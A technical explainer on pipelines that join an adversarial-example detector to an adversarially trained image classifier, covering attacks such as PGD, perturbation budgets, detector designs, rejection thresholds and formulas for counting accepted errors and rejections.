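# Joining an adversarial-example detector to an adversarially trained classifier: how the pipeline works, what it guarantees and how it fails

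## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the option to withhold an answer

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning classifier give it the wrong label. The two main kinds of defence are adversarial training and detection. In adversarial training, developers train the classifier on altered inputs until it labels many of them correctly. Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector that decides whether to accept each input. A developer can also combine the two in a pipeline, which outputs a rejection (written ⊥) if the detector flags the input and the adversarially trained classifier's label otherwise. Most of the evidence on how well such pipelines work comes from image classification.

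### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a panda to the image classifier GoogLeNet, which labelled it correctly with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern that moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The wrong label had much higher confidence than the right one, so checking for low-confidence predictions would not catch this attack.

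Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the way small changes add up in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves all n values by ε, each in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour pictures in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Moving every number in this way by 8/255 of its range shifts the total as far as moving about 96 values of average weight from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because it mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work, and the panda example suggests they were right.

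An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different one. A claim about robustness therefore needs to state the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, and the norm used to measure it. *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the three usual norms. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to about 3% of its range. All three norms only roughly measure whether a person would notice the change, and there is no consensus on which is best.

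Within the budget, the attacker's job is to find the change that does the most harm. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack classifiers and to train them. It runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image. This shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it makes the classifier more wrong.
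3. Move every value a small step α in the harmful direction.
4. If any value has left the budget, pull it back to the edge (the "projection"), then return to step 2.

Each round computes x′ ← Π(x′ + α·sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. The panda attack takes only one such step, of size ε.

### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

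min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, (x, y) a training image and its true label, S the set of changes the budget allows, and L the loss, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the developer the outer minimization. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it runs PGD against the current network, then updates the network on the altered images with their true labels.

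To see what this buys, Mądry and colleagues trained the same large network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Its accuracy came out like this:

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised accuracy under PGD from almost zero to nearly half, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points. The network in the middle row, which was trained on one-step attacks, classified 95% of one-step adversarial examples correctly but none of the PGD examples.

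 The one-step attack produces such a narrow range of alterations that the network had overfitted to them.

In theory, the min-max problem offers a guarantee, because if the loss stays small for every allowed change, no allowed change fools the classifier. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around individual images and kept reaching similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also reported that one of their networks for handwritten digits looked very robust to PGD in the L2 norm, but an attack that used no gradients showed that it was not. A measured robust accuracy (the share of inputs that a classifier without a reject option labels correctly under attack) is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest allowed attack, and a better attack might lower it.

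Researchers mostly report results under AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of attacks that needs no tuning, so that such figures are comparable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts: two automated versions of PGD with different loss functions, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can expose a network that seems robust only because its gradients are uninformative. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks its entries by AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the whole defence. AutoAttack searches for inputs that the classifier mislabels, so it doesn't fully test a pipeline, where the attacker needs an input that the detector also accepts.

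### How robust classifiers are in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 correctly labels 75.28% of images under AutoAttack and 93.6% of unaltered images. The model comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which started with an adversarially trained network that scored 73.71% and replaced internal values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. It also blocks gradients in that region, so the 1.57-point gain is probably a little less reliable than the original score.

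Other papers report similar results. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% robust accuracy with a different architecture and mostly synthetic training images, and kept 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reported 76.4% using a custom protocol that runs a PGD-based attack on stand-in versions of the model, followed by Square Attack. This protocol seems to overstate robustness slightly, since it gave 74.1% for a model that scores 73.71% on RobustBench.

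The best classifiers still mislabel roughly one attacked image in four. The RobustBench leader gets 6.4% of images wrong without any attack, and attacks make it mislabel another 18%.

Some of the remaining errors may be on images that people can't classify either. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had mislabelled. If people are assumed to label all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%. The study was small, but it suggests that a budget of 8/255 is enough to make some of these tiny pictures unrecognisable. Declining to answer seems to be the sensible output for those pictures.

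Clean accuracy has recovered a good deal since 2017, though not completely. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with ordinary counterparts of the same or a closely related architecture, and found them 7.59 points less accurate on average. The gap was 7.92 points when only exact matches were counted. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the average gap was 17.47 points. Anyone adding a detector starts from this reduced accuracy, and the detector will also reject some good inputs.

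### Detectors, thresholds and error rates

A detector usually computes a score and then uses it to make a decision. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form. A function M(x) measures how certain the system is about input x. The system returns the classifier's output if M(x) is at least a threshold t, and "don't know" otherwise. The score might be the classifier's own confidence, or it might come from a separate network. Some detectors measure suspicion instead of certainty, so they reject inputs that score above the threshold.

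A stricter threshold t makes the detector reject more attacked inputs, but also more unaltered ones. The true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it rejects. If a detector is tested on 1,000 images of each kind and rejects 800 attacked images and 50 unaltered ones, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. A stricter threshold might raise these rates to 90% and 15%. Some papers use the terms differently. Pang and colleagues define the true positive rate as the share of correctly classified inputs that the system keeps, so a high value means few needless rejections.

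The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is useful for comparing scores before anyone has picked a threshold, but less useful for judging a working system, because it includes thresholds nobody would use, such as those that reject half of all ordinary inputs. A detector with a good AUC can still miss many attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Both the AUC and the true positive rate also depend on which attacks the test included.

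### Certificates

All the figures so far are empirical, obtained by running an attack and counting the failures. A certificate is a proof that a model's output does not change anywhere within a stated distance of an input. The proof is short for a linear model with two classes, which computes w·x + b and whose sign gives the label. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can change w·x + b by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If w·x + b is further from zero than that, no attack within the budget, known or unknown, can change the label.

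Certifying deep networks requires much more elaborate methods, and RobustBench concentrates on empirical robustness, although it also accepts models with verified robustness. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates on inputs the classifier labels correctly give a lower bound. The labels must be correct because a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a classifier that answered "cat" to everything would be certified on every image.

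### Why put the two together

If an adversarially trained classifier still mislabels a quarter of attacked images, adding a detector that catches even half of those errors would be worthwhile, provided that it does not reject too many good inputs.

Adversarial training also changes what the detector should look for. An ordinary classifier mislabels nearly every attacked input, so detecting attacks is much the same as detecting inputs it will mislabel. An adversarially trained classifier labels most attacked inputs correctly, and rejecting those does not improve accuracy. Pang and colleagues therefore argue for rejecting inputs that the classifier will probably mislabel, whether or not they have been attacked.

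They also measured how much a better rejection score could improve accuracy. Their adversarially trained network had 53.58% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. When they rejected its least confident answers, with a threshold that kept 95% of the correct ones, accuracy on the remaining inputs rose only to 57.23%. When they instead used the probability that the network assigned to the true label, accuracy rose to 88.75%, but no real detector can use that score because it requires knowing the answer in advance. Goodfellow and colleagues had also found confidence unreliable in 2014. When their adversarially trained network mislabelled an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

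Two-stage defences are almost as old as modern adversarial training. *Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples* introduced one called MagNet in 2017. It addresses the problem that an ordinary classifier has to label every image, even one that contains nothing it was trained to recognise. MagNet uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and trains them only on normal images. Its detectors reject an image that lies too far from what the autoencoders have learned. An image that passes goes through a "reformer", another autoencoder, which moves it closer to normal images before the classifier labels it. The detectors are meant to catch large alterations, and the reformer is meant to repair small ones.

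MagNet kept accuracy above 99% on handwritten digits for nine of the ten attacks tried when the attacker did not know the defence's parameters. Its performance fell sharply when the attacker did know them, as it did for other early detectors, and one attack aimed at the reformer always succeeded. The paper proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each run, which raised accuracy against that attack to 80% as long as the attacker could not predict the choice. MagNet did not require an adversarially trained classifier, but the paper presented it as an addition to adversarial training and suggested that a more robust classifier might make it work better.

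## Ways of joining the detector to the classifier

Let C(x) be the label that the classifier gives to an input x, and let D(x) be the detector's decision, with 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". The pipeline is then a single function:

S(x) = ⊥ if D(x) = 1, and S(x) = C(x) otherwise.

A routing cascade has the same form, except that a second model's label replaces ⊥.

The detector and classifier can run in either order without changing the output, as long as D and C are fixed, so that each gives the same result for x whatever ran before it. If the detector runs first, the pipeline outputs ⊥ and stops when D(x) = 1, and otherwise runs the classifier and outputs C(x). If the classifier runs first, the pipeline computes C(x), then outputs ⊥ instead if D(x) = 1. MagNet, which repairs an image before classifying it, fits the same description if the repair step counts as part of C.

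The order affects how much compute the pipeline uses. If the detector uses k_D per input, the classifier uses k_C, and the detector rejects a share r of inputs, then running the detector first uses k_D + (1 − r)·k_C per input on average, while running the classifier first uses k_D + k_C. When 5% of inputs are rejected, running the detector first saves only 5% of the classifier's compute, so the order hardly matters on ordinary traffic. Running both at once gives the shortest wait.

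The order also limits the information the detector can use. A detector that runs first has only the image. One that runs after the classifier can also use the label, the confidence, and the activations, which are the values that the network's layers compute on the way to a label. This choice affects how much the detector's mistakes overlap with the classifier's. Suppose the classifier mislabels 25% of attacked inputs and the detector accepts half of all attacked inputs. The share of attacked inputs that are both mislabeled and accepted can then range from zero, if the detector rejects every mislabeled input, to 25%, if it accepts them all, which is the same error rate as with no detector.

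### What the detector should reject

The case that Pang and colleagues make for rejecting mislabelled inputs, rather than all attacked ones, is easiest to see with numbers.

If a classifier correctly labels 750 of 1,000 attacked images, which is about the current best, a perfect attack detector still rejects all 1,000. A perfect detector of mislabelling also stops every error but rejects only 250 images, so the pipeline returns 750 correct labels. The same classifier mislabels about 64 of 1,000 unaltered images. The attack detector accepts these mistakes because the images weren't attacked, while the mislabelling detector rejects them.

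Detecting attacks as such can still be useful, because an operator may want to know that someone is attacking the system, and because a detector of mislabelling needs retraining whenever the developer changes the classifier. But if the aim is a pipeline that gives correct answers, mislabelling seems the better target. Most detectors target attacks, probably because their designers had ordinary classifiers in mind.

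### Detectors that read only the image

The simplest detector takes the image and outputs "clean" or "attacked", without using the classifier. Gong, Wang and Ku trained a separate network to do this in 2017. According to *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021), their detector did not generalise well to attacks missing from its training data and was sensitive to changes in the perturbation budget.

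The detector can be a statistical test, which does not need to be trained on attacks. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) computes the sum of the squares of each image's smallest components and flags the image if that sum lies outside the middle 90% of values for clean images. The test therefore rejects 10% of clean images, but the developer can lower this rate by widening the range.

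These detectors may need only a short calculation or a whole second network. Their errors are the least correlated with the classifier's, since they share no parameters or activations with it. But they have no information about which label the classifier will give, so even a very good detector would reject many images that an adversarially trained classifier would have labelled correctly.

### Detectors that read the activations

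*FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) describes a common structure for detectors that read activations. A small detector on each chosen layer scores how typical the activations are of each class. A combiner merges these scores, and the system rejects the input if no class scores above a threshold.

Many of these detectors compare the activations with stored examples, called prototypes, which makes them slow. One three-layer detector needed 25,555 prototypes for CIFAR-10. FADER replaces the stored examples with a radial basis function network, in which each prototype zᵢ contributes

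wᵢ · exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / γᵢ)

to a class's score. Here z is the input's activations, wᵢ is a weight, and γᵢ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance. Training adjusts the position and width of each prototype, so far fewer are enough. FADER cut the three-layer detector to 900 prototypes, and a one-layer detector from about 5,300 to 100. Crecchi and colleagues report no drop in performance, but their own figures show the three-layer version's accuracy on unaltered images falling from 91.3% to 89.2%. They also set every threshold to reject 10% of unaltered images, which would be too many for most uses.

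In the reviewed designs, the final label comes from the detector's own class scores, and the original classifier's output is not used. To build the pipeline S(x), a developer would keep only the detector's decision to accept or reject the input and take the label from the adversarially trained classifier.

Suppose a detector attached to the classifier's last hidden layer checks a photograph of a cat. Each class has one prototype, and an image at distance d from that prototype scores exp(−d²/4) for the class. The detector rejects the image if its highest score is below 0.5. The numbers in this example are invented.

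| Photograph | Distance to cat, dog | Score for cat, dog | Classifier's label | Pipeline's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0, 3.0 | 0.78, 0.11 | cat | cat |
| Attacked, but the classifier holds | 1.5, 2.4 | 0.57, 0.24 | cat | cat |
| Attacked, and the classifier fails | 2.0, 1.8 | 0.37, 0.44 | dog | ⊥ |
| Attacked with the detector in mind | 2.6, 1.2 | 0.18, 0.70 | dog | dog |

The unaltered photograph's activations lie close to the cat prototype, so the detector accepts it and the pipeline outputs "cat". An attack moves the activations towards the dog prototype. Adversarial training is meant to keep the label at "cat", and often does. If the label changes, the activations may fall between the two classes, where both scores are low and the detector rejects the image. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep altering the image until its activations look typical of a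 dog, so that the detector accepts the wrong label.

Crecchi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real images. Small alterations moved images into regions far from the training data, where the detectors rejected them. Larger alterations moved them into another class, where the detectors could no longer distinguish them from normal images of that class. Their networks had only ordinary training, though. Adversarial training should make the outcome in the last row of the table harder to reach, because it limits how much a small change to the image can alter the classifier's output.

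Adversarial training also seems to make it harder to detect attacks from the classifier's activations. Pang and colleagues found that activations are arranged much less regularly in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one, which breaks the statistical assumptions behind these detectors. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, five activation statistics separated correct from incorrect labels with AUCs of only 0.46 to 0.66, compared with 0.77 for the network's own confidence. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) found that clean and attacked images overlap even in an ordinary classifier's activations, so distance alone can hardly distinguish them. The two stages' errors are closely linked in this design because the attack fools the classifier by changing the same activations that the detector reads.

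Other designs don't use prototypes. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that checks whether a network's layers are consistent with one another. Its extra modules have about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier, while the rival detector BEYOND needs an outside model with about twelve times as many.

### Detectors that compare two predictions

A second model can check the classifier's answer. In the simplest version, the pipeline rejects an input when the two models give different labels. To succeed, an attacker must then make both models give the same wrong label. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) defines a successful attack this way.

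Using two models roughly doubles the computation, since both must be trained and both must run on every input. An attack on one model often fools another, and similar models are more likely to share errors. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (2018) therefore uses two different architectures and feeds both models' output probabilities to a small classifier that decides whether to reject the input. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains several models to agree on clean images but disagree on randomly altered ones. Feature squeezing, described in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018), takes less computation. It uses a single model and compares its prediction for the original image with its prediction for a simplified copy.

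Requiring exact agreement makes the pipeline reject clean images when one model is more accurate than the other. If one model labels 93% of clean images correctly and the other 86%, they disagree on at least 7%, and the pipeline rejects all of those. This is a problem when pairing an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a softer rule for such a pair. It keeps an ordinary classifier and adversarially trains a copy of it as a "verifier". The suspicion score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label, ŷ. Each label has its own threshold, set to reject about 5% of clean images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was about 93% accurate and the verifier about 86%, but the detector rejected only 5.6% of the images. Both models together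 took 0.36 milliseconds per image. The robust model does the checking and the ordinary model supplies the label, which reverses the usual arrangement. This keeps the ordinary model's higher accuracy, but the pipeline has to reject almost every attacked image, because the ordinary model will have mislabelled it.

### Detectors that read the classifier's confidence

Using the classifier's own confidence to detect adversarial examples takes no extra computation, since the classifier has already produced it. This method also makes the two stages most dependent on each other, because an attack that makes the classifier very confident in a wrong label defeats both.

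A related approach measures how far the input is from the nearest decision boundary, where the label would change. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, analysed a pipeline that takes an adversarially trained classifier and rejects everything within a distance γ of a boundary. Let F(m) be the share of unaltered images whose distance from the boundary is below m, counting the distance as negative if the label is wrong. Then:

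- The pipeline rejects or mislabels a share F(γ) of unaltered images.
- An attacker with budget ε can cause accepted errors on at most a share F(ε − γ).

The attacker has to move a correctly labelled image across the boundary and then a further γ beyond it, which leaves only ε − γ for reaching the boundary. Raising γ therefore reduces accepted errors but increases needless rejections. Computing the exact distance to the boundary is infeasible for a deep network, so Laidlaw and Feizi instead attacked every incoming image and rejected it if the attack changed its label. This takes a lot of computation, and a failed attack does not prove that the boundary is far away.

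Pang and colleagues try to correct the confidence instead. Write p for the confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted label, and q for the probability that the network gives to the true label, which would be the ideal score if a detector could know it. They add a small network that outputs a correction A between 0 and 1, and define the rectified confidence as

R = p · A.

Training pushes R towards q, so the ideal correction is A* = q/p. This is 1 when the label is right and less than 1 when it is wrong. If a network gives a picture of a cat 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", the ideal correction is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and R is 0.2. The small network shares the classifier's features, so it adds little to training time or model size. Training time rose from 316 to 320 seconds per pass through the data, and the saved model grew from 44.7 to 45.3 megabytes.

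Their coupling theorem combines a threshold on p with a threshold on R. Suppose that A is within ξ/2 of A*, for some 0 ≤ ξ < 1, and that p > 1/(2 − ξ), or equivalently p(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2.

- If the label is right, A* = 1. So A is at least 1 − ξ/2, and R ≥ p(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2.
- If the label is wrong, q is at most 1 − p. So R ≤ q + pξ/2 ≤ 1 − p(1 − ξ/2) < 1/2.

Among inputs that meet these conditions, R is therefore above 1/2 for every correctly labelled one and below 1/2 for every mislabelled one. If ξ = 0.5, the confidence must be above 0.67 and the correction must be accurate to within 0.25. The theorem also allows the error to be measured as a ratio. It guarantees nothing for a correction that is always 1/2, which amounts to random guessing, because the error could be as large as 1/2. That would mean ξ = 1 and a required confidence above 1, which is impossible.

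The result is much weaker than a certificate, because nobody can check the error in A on a new input without knowing the true label, and an attacker can search for inputs where that error is large. Pang and colleagues say that only about half of attacked inputs have the property. They also estimate that learning A with ξ = 0.1 is comparable to a classification problem with 20 classes, twice as many as CIFAR-10 has. In their main experiments they used R alone, without the threshold on p, so the theorem does not cover the system they measured.

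### Training the classifier to reject

Instead of adding a detector to a finished classifier, a developer can train the two together. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, keep confidence as the rejection score but train the network to have low confidence on attacked images. Half of each batch is unaltered. For the other half, the training program searches for the change δ that gives the highest confidence in any wrong label. It then trains the network towards this target:

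λ · (the true label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class), where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ.

With ρ = 10, the setting Stutz and colleagues use, a change that uses a tenth of the budget gives λ ≈ 0.35, so on CIFAR-10 the target for the true class is about 41%. At half the budget, λ is about 0.001 and the target is almost exactly 10% for every class. Standard adversarial training instead trains the classifier to predict the correct label confidently everywhere within the budget. Stutz and colleagues argue that low confidence extends more sensibly than confident correct labels to larger or different changes.

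Their CIFAR-10 results partly support this. They set the threshold to keep 99% of correctly labelled clean images, used an L∞ budget of 0.03 (almost the usual 8/255), and compared their method with standard adversarial training on the same mix of clean and attacked images. Under the kind of attack used in training, their method's error rate on accepted inputs was 68.4%, slightly worse than the standard method's 62.7%. Under L2 attacks, which neither method was trained on, their error rate was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for the standard method. Their error rate on accepted clean images was also much lower, at 6.7% compared with 15.5%. But when the L∞ budget was doubled, both methods had error rates above 92%.

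The method also makes evaluation harder. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the strongest single attack run produced 23.6% error, but taking the worst result for each image across 84 runs produced 39.1%, so testing with only one attack would have greatly overestimated the defence.

Another option is to give the network an extra "reject" class, as in Laidlaw and Feizi's CARL. On a clean image, the loss is the usual −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true label. On an attacked image, one version of the loss is −log(p_y + p_a), where p_a is the probability of rejecting, so either a correct label or a rejection keeps it low. The attacks used in training must therefore find images that the network both mislabels and accepts. The extra class adds almost no computation at run time, but one network makes both decisions, so their errors are closely linked.

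*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a classifier together with a separate rejection function. The loss is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong label and c for a rejection, where c lies between 0 and 1/2. If c were 1/2 or more, rejecting would be no better than guessing between two classes. Training minimises the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. An attack that forces a rejection therefore still causes a loss of c, whereas CARL assigns no loss to rejecting an attacked image. Kato and colleagues prove a bound on how well the training loss predicts the loss on new data, but only for linear models. The basic method handles two classes, and extending it to more requires heuristics.

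Pang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 using the same network architecture. The accuracies below are for accepted images, with thresholds that keep at least 95% of the correctly labelled ones. The AUC measures how well the score separates correctly labelled attacked images from mislabelled ones.

| Method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked (8/255) | AUC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
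| Standard adversarial training, confidence | 86.5% | 57.3% | 0.768 |
| Standard adversarial training, rectified confidence | 86.9% | 58.2% | 0.776 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 92.4% | 51.7% | 0.637 |
| CARL | 85.5% | 51.7% | 0.539 |
| ATRO | 73.4% | 36.0% | 0.654 |

Plain confidence on a standard adversarially trained network did better under attack than all three methods that build rejection into training, and rectified confidence added less than a point. These attacks targeted only the classifier, so the figures in every row probably overstate robustness. A stronger attack that tried each wrong label in turn reduced confidence-calibrated training to 34.2%, but rectified confidence only to 56.2%. Most of the robustness with rectified confidence comes from the classifier, which would have labelled many of the attacked images correctly anyway.

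## Counting acceptances and rejections across the stages

Pang and colleagues compared the systems' accuracy only on the images that each one accepted. A system can score well on that measure by accepting very few images, so a fair assessment of a pipeline must also count its rejections, separately for unaltered and attacked inputs.

### Unaltered inputs

On an unaltered input, the classifier is right or wrong, and the detector accepts or rejects. Only a correct label that the detector accepts counts towards system clean accuracy. This gives

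system clean accuracy = P(label correct) − P(label correct and detector fires).

The detector lowers accuracy on clean inputs by at most its false positive rate, and by less if the classifier would have mislabeled some of the rejected inputs.

Yun and colleagues measured system clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, using an ordinary classifier and a detector that checks whether the network's layers are consistent with one another. The classifier alone labelled 92.5% of unaltered images correctly. With the detector added, system clean accuracy was 88.7% at a false positive rate of 5%, 84.7% at 10%, and 48.7% at 50%.

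At the 5% setting, the pipeline therefore lost 3.8 percentage points of correct labels, and the other 1.2 points of rejections were images the classifier had mislabelled. The detector rejected about 4% of the correctly labelled images and 16% of the mislabelled ones. It seems to detect some ordinary mistakes, even though its designers built it to find attacks.

### Attacked inputs

For an attacked input, let K be the event that the classifier's label is correct, and Q the event that the detector fires. The pipeline handles the input safely if either happens, so

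system robust accuracy = P(K or Q) = P(K) + P(Q and not K).

The second term is the detector's whole contribution. Whatever is left over, P(not K and not Q), is the share of accepted errors.

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, already counted this way. They reported clean accuracy as the share of inputs that were both classified correctly and accepted, and error under attack as the share that were both misclassified and accepted. Their term "false positive rate" can mislead, because "positive" in their paper means a natural input. The rate is the share of attacked inputs that are misclassified and accepted.

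If we know only P(K) and P(Q), we can only put limits on the result:

max(P(K), P(Q)) ≤ system robust accuracy ≤ min(1, P(K) + P(Q)).

These limits are 75% and 100% for the earlier pairing of a classifier with 75% robust accuracy and a detector that rejects half of all attacked inputs.

People often assume that the two events are independent, which gives P(Q) + (1 − P(Q))·P(K), or 87.5% in this example. The exact formula looks similar:

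system robust accuracy = P(K) + (1 − P(K))·P(Q | not K).

Here P(Q | not K) is the detection rate among mislabelled inputs. The independence formula replaces it with the detection rate among all attacked inputs, which may be higher or lower. Yun and colleagues' results at a false positive rate of 5% show the difference. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and targeted only the classifier.

| Attack | Classifier alone | True positive rate | Independence formula | Measured system robust accuracy |
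|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 25.8% | 84.8% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

In the last two rows the classifier is always wrong, so the result depends only on the detector and the formula involves no approximation. In the first row, the detector caught 88% of the mislabelled images but only 77% of the correctly labelled ones, so the formula was too pessimistic. With adversarially trained classifiers, the formula was off by 3.4 to 6.2 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

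Some papers report the detection rate on successful attacks only. In *VoteAlign*, for example, Wan and Yang (2026) attacked 5,000 photographs and counted only the 3,066 that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. Their detector caught all but one of these (99.97%). Unlike a rate measured on all attacked inputs, this kind of rate can be used directly in the exact formula if P(K) is also calculated over the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

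System robust accuracy also counts every rejection of an attacked input as a success. Subtracting the true positive rate from it gives the share of attacked inputs that receive a correct label. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, that share is 5.7%, compared with 47.2% for the classifier alone. The pipeline made far fewer mistakes but also returned far fewer correct answers, which matters if the attacker's aim is to cause rejections. A detector that rejected everything would have a system robust accuracy of 100%, so the figure means little without the clean accuracy at the same threshold.

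### When more than one stage can reject

Many systems have more than one stage that can reject an input. A developer might put a detector in front of a classifier that itself declines to answer when its confidence is low. If the first stage rejects a share r₁ of inputs, and the second rejects a share r₂ of the inputs that reach it, the total is

r₁ + (1 − r₁)·r₂.

This is exact if the developer measures r₂ on inputs that the first stage accepted. For more stages, the total rejection rate is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, with each rate measured on the inputs that all earlier stages accepted. For example, three stages that each reject 5% of the inputs they receive reject 14.3% of all inputs.

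Developers usually test each stage separately on all the clean images, which makes the formula inexact. Suppose the first stage rejects 50 of 1,000 clean images (5%) and the second, tested on the same 1,000, rejects 30 (3%). The pipeline's total false positive rate is 5% if all 30 are among the 50, and 8% if none are. If 10 are, the second stage rejects 20 of the 950 images that reach it, so r₂ is 2.1% and the total is 7%. If the two stages' rejections were independent, the total would be 5% + 95% × 3% = 7.85%, which is close to the worst case.

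The system described so far rejects an input if either stage rejects it, but it could instead require both stages to reject it. Researchers in medical testing have studied the same choice, and *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the first rule "believe the positive" and the second "believe the negative". The limits below follow those in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*. The true positive rates of 85% and 80% are invented.

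| Rule | False positives, from 5% and 3% | If independent | True positives, from 85% and 80% | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if either objects | 5% to 8% | 7.85% | 85% to 100% | 97% |
| Reject only if both object | 0% to 3% | 0.15% | 65% to 80% | 68% |

Under the second rule, the stages' false positive rates multiply if their errors are independent, so two mediocre stages appear to give a tiny combined rate. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* uses this multiplication but warns that real test results may be correlated. Its example is a PCR test and an antibody test for the same virus. Antibodies can take weeks to develop, and by then the PCR test may be negative again.

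Multiplying the rejection rates of two checks can badly underestimate how often both reject the same image, as Wan and Yang's detector shows. It rejects an image only if an average of three scores is above a threshold and a separate linear classifier also rejects the image. They trained the detector ten times and tested each version on 100,000 clean images. On average, the score check rejected about 77 images, the linear classifier rejected about 48, and both rejected about 29 of the same images. If the checks had been independent, they would both have rejected only about 0.04 images, so the actual overlap is nearly 800 times higher. Both checks read the same internal features of the same network, so it is not surprising that they often reject the same clean images.

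The second check still removed 62% of the first one's false alarms, and raised the number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066. But a developer can also reduce false alarms by making a single threshold stricter. Wan and Yang tried this, allowing each rule at most 30 false alarms and choosing the best threshold after the fact. The linear classifier alone then missed 0.9 attacks on average, compared with 1.7 for the combined rule and 3.0 for the score alone. These differences are about one or two images, so they are weak evidence, but they don't favor the combined rule over the linear classifier alone with a well-chosen threshold.

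The choice of rule also affects security, because an attacker has to get past both stages if either can reject an input, but only one if both must reject it. None of the attacks in this test targeted the detector, so the results don't measure the weakness of requiring both stages to reject.

### Rare attacks

False positive rates of 5% are common in research papers. They look small, but most systems receive far more ordinary inputs than attacks.

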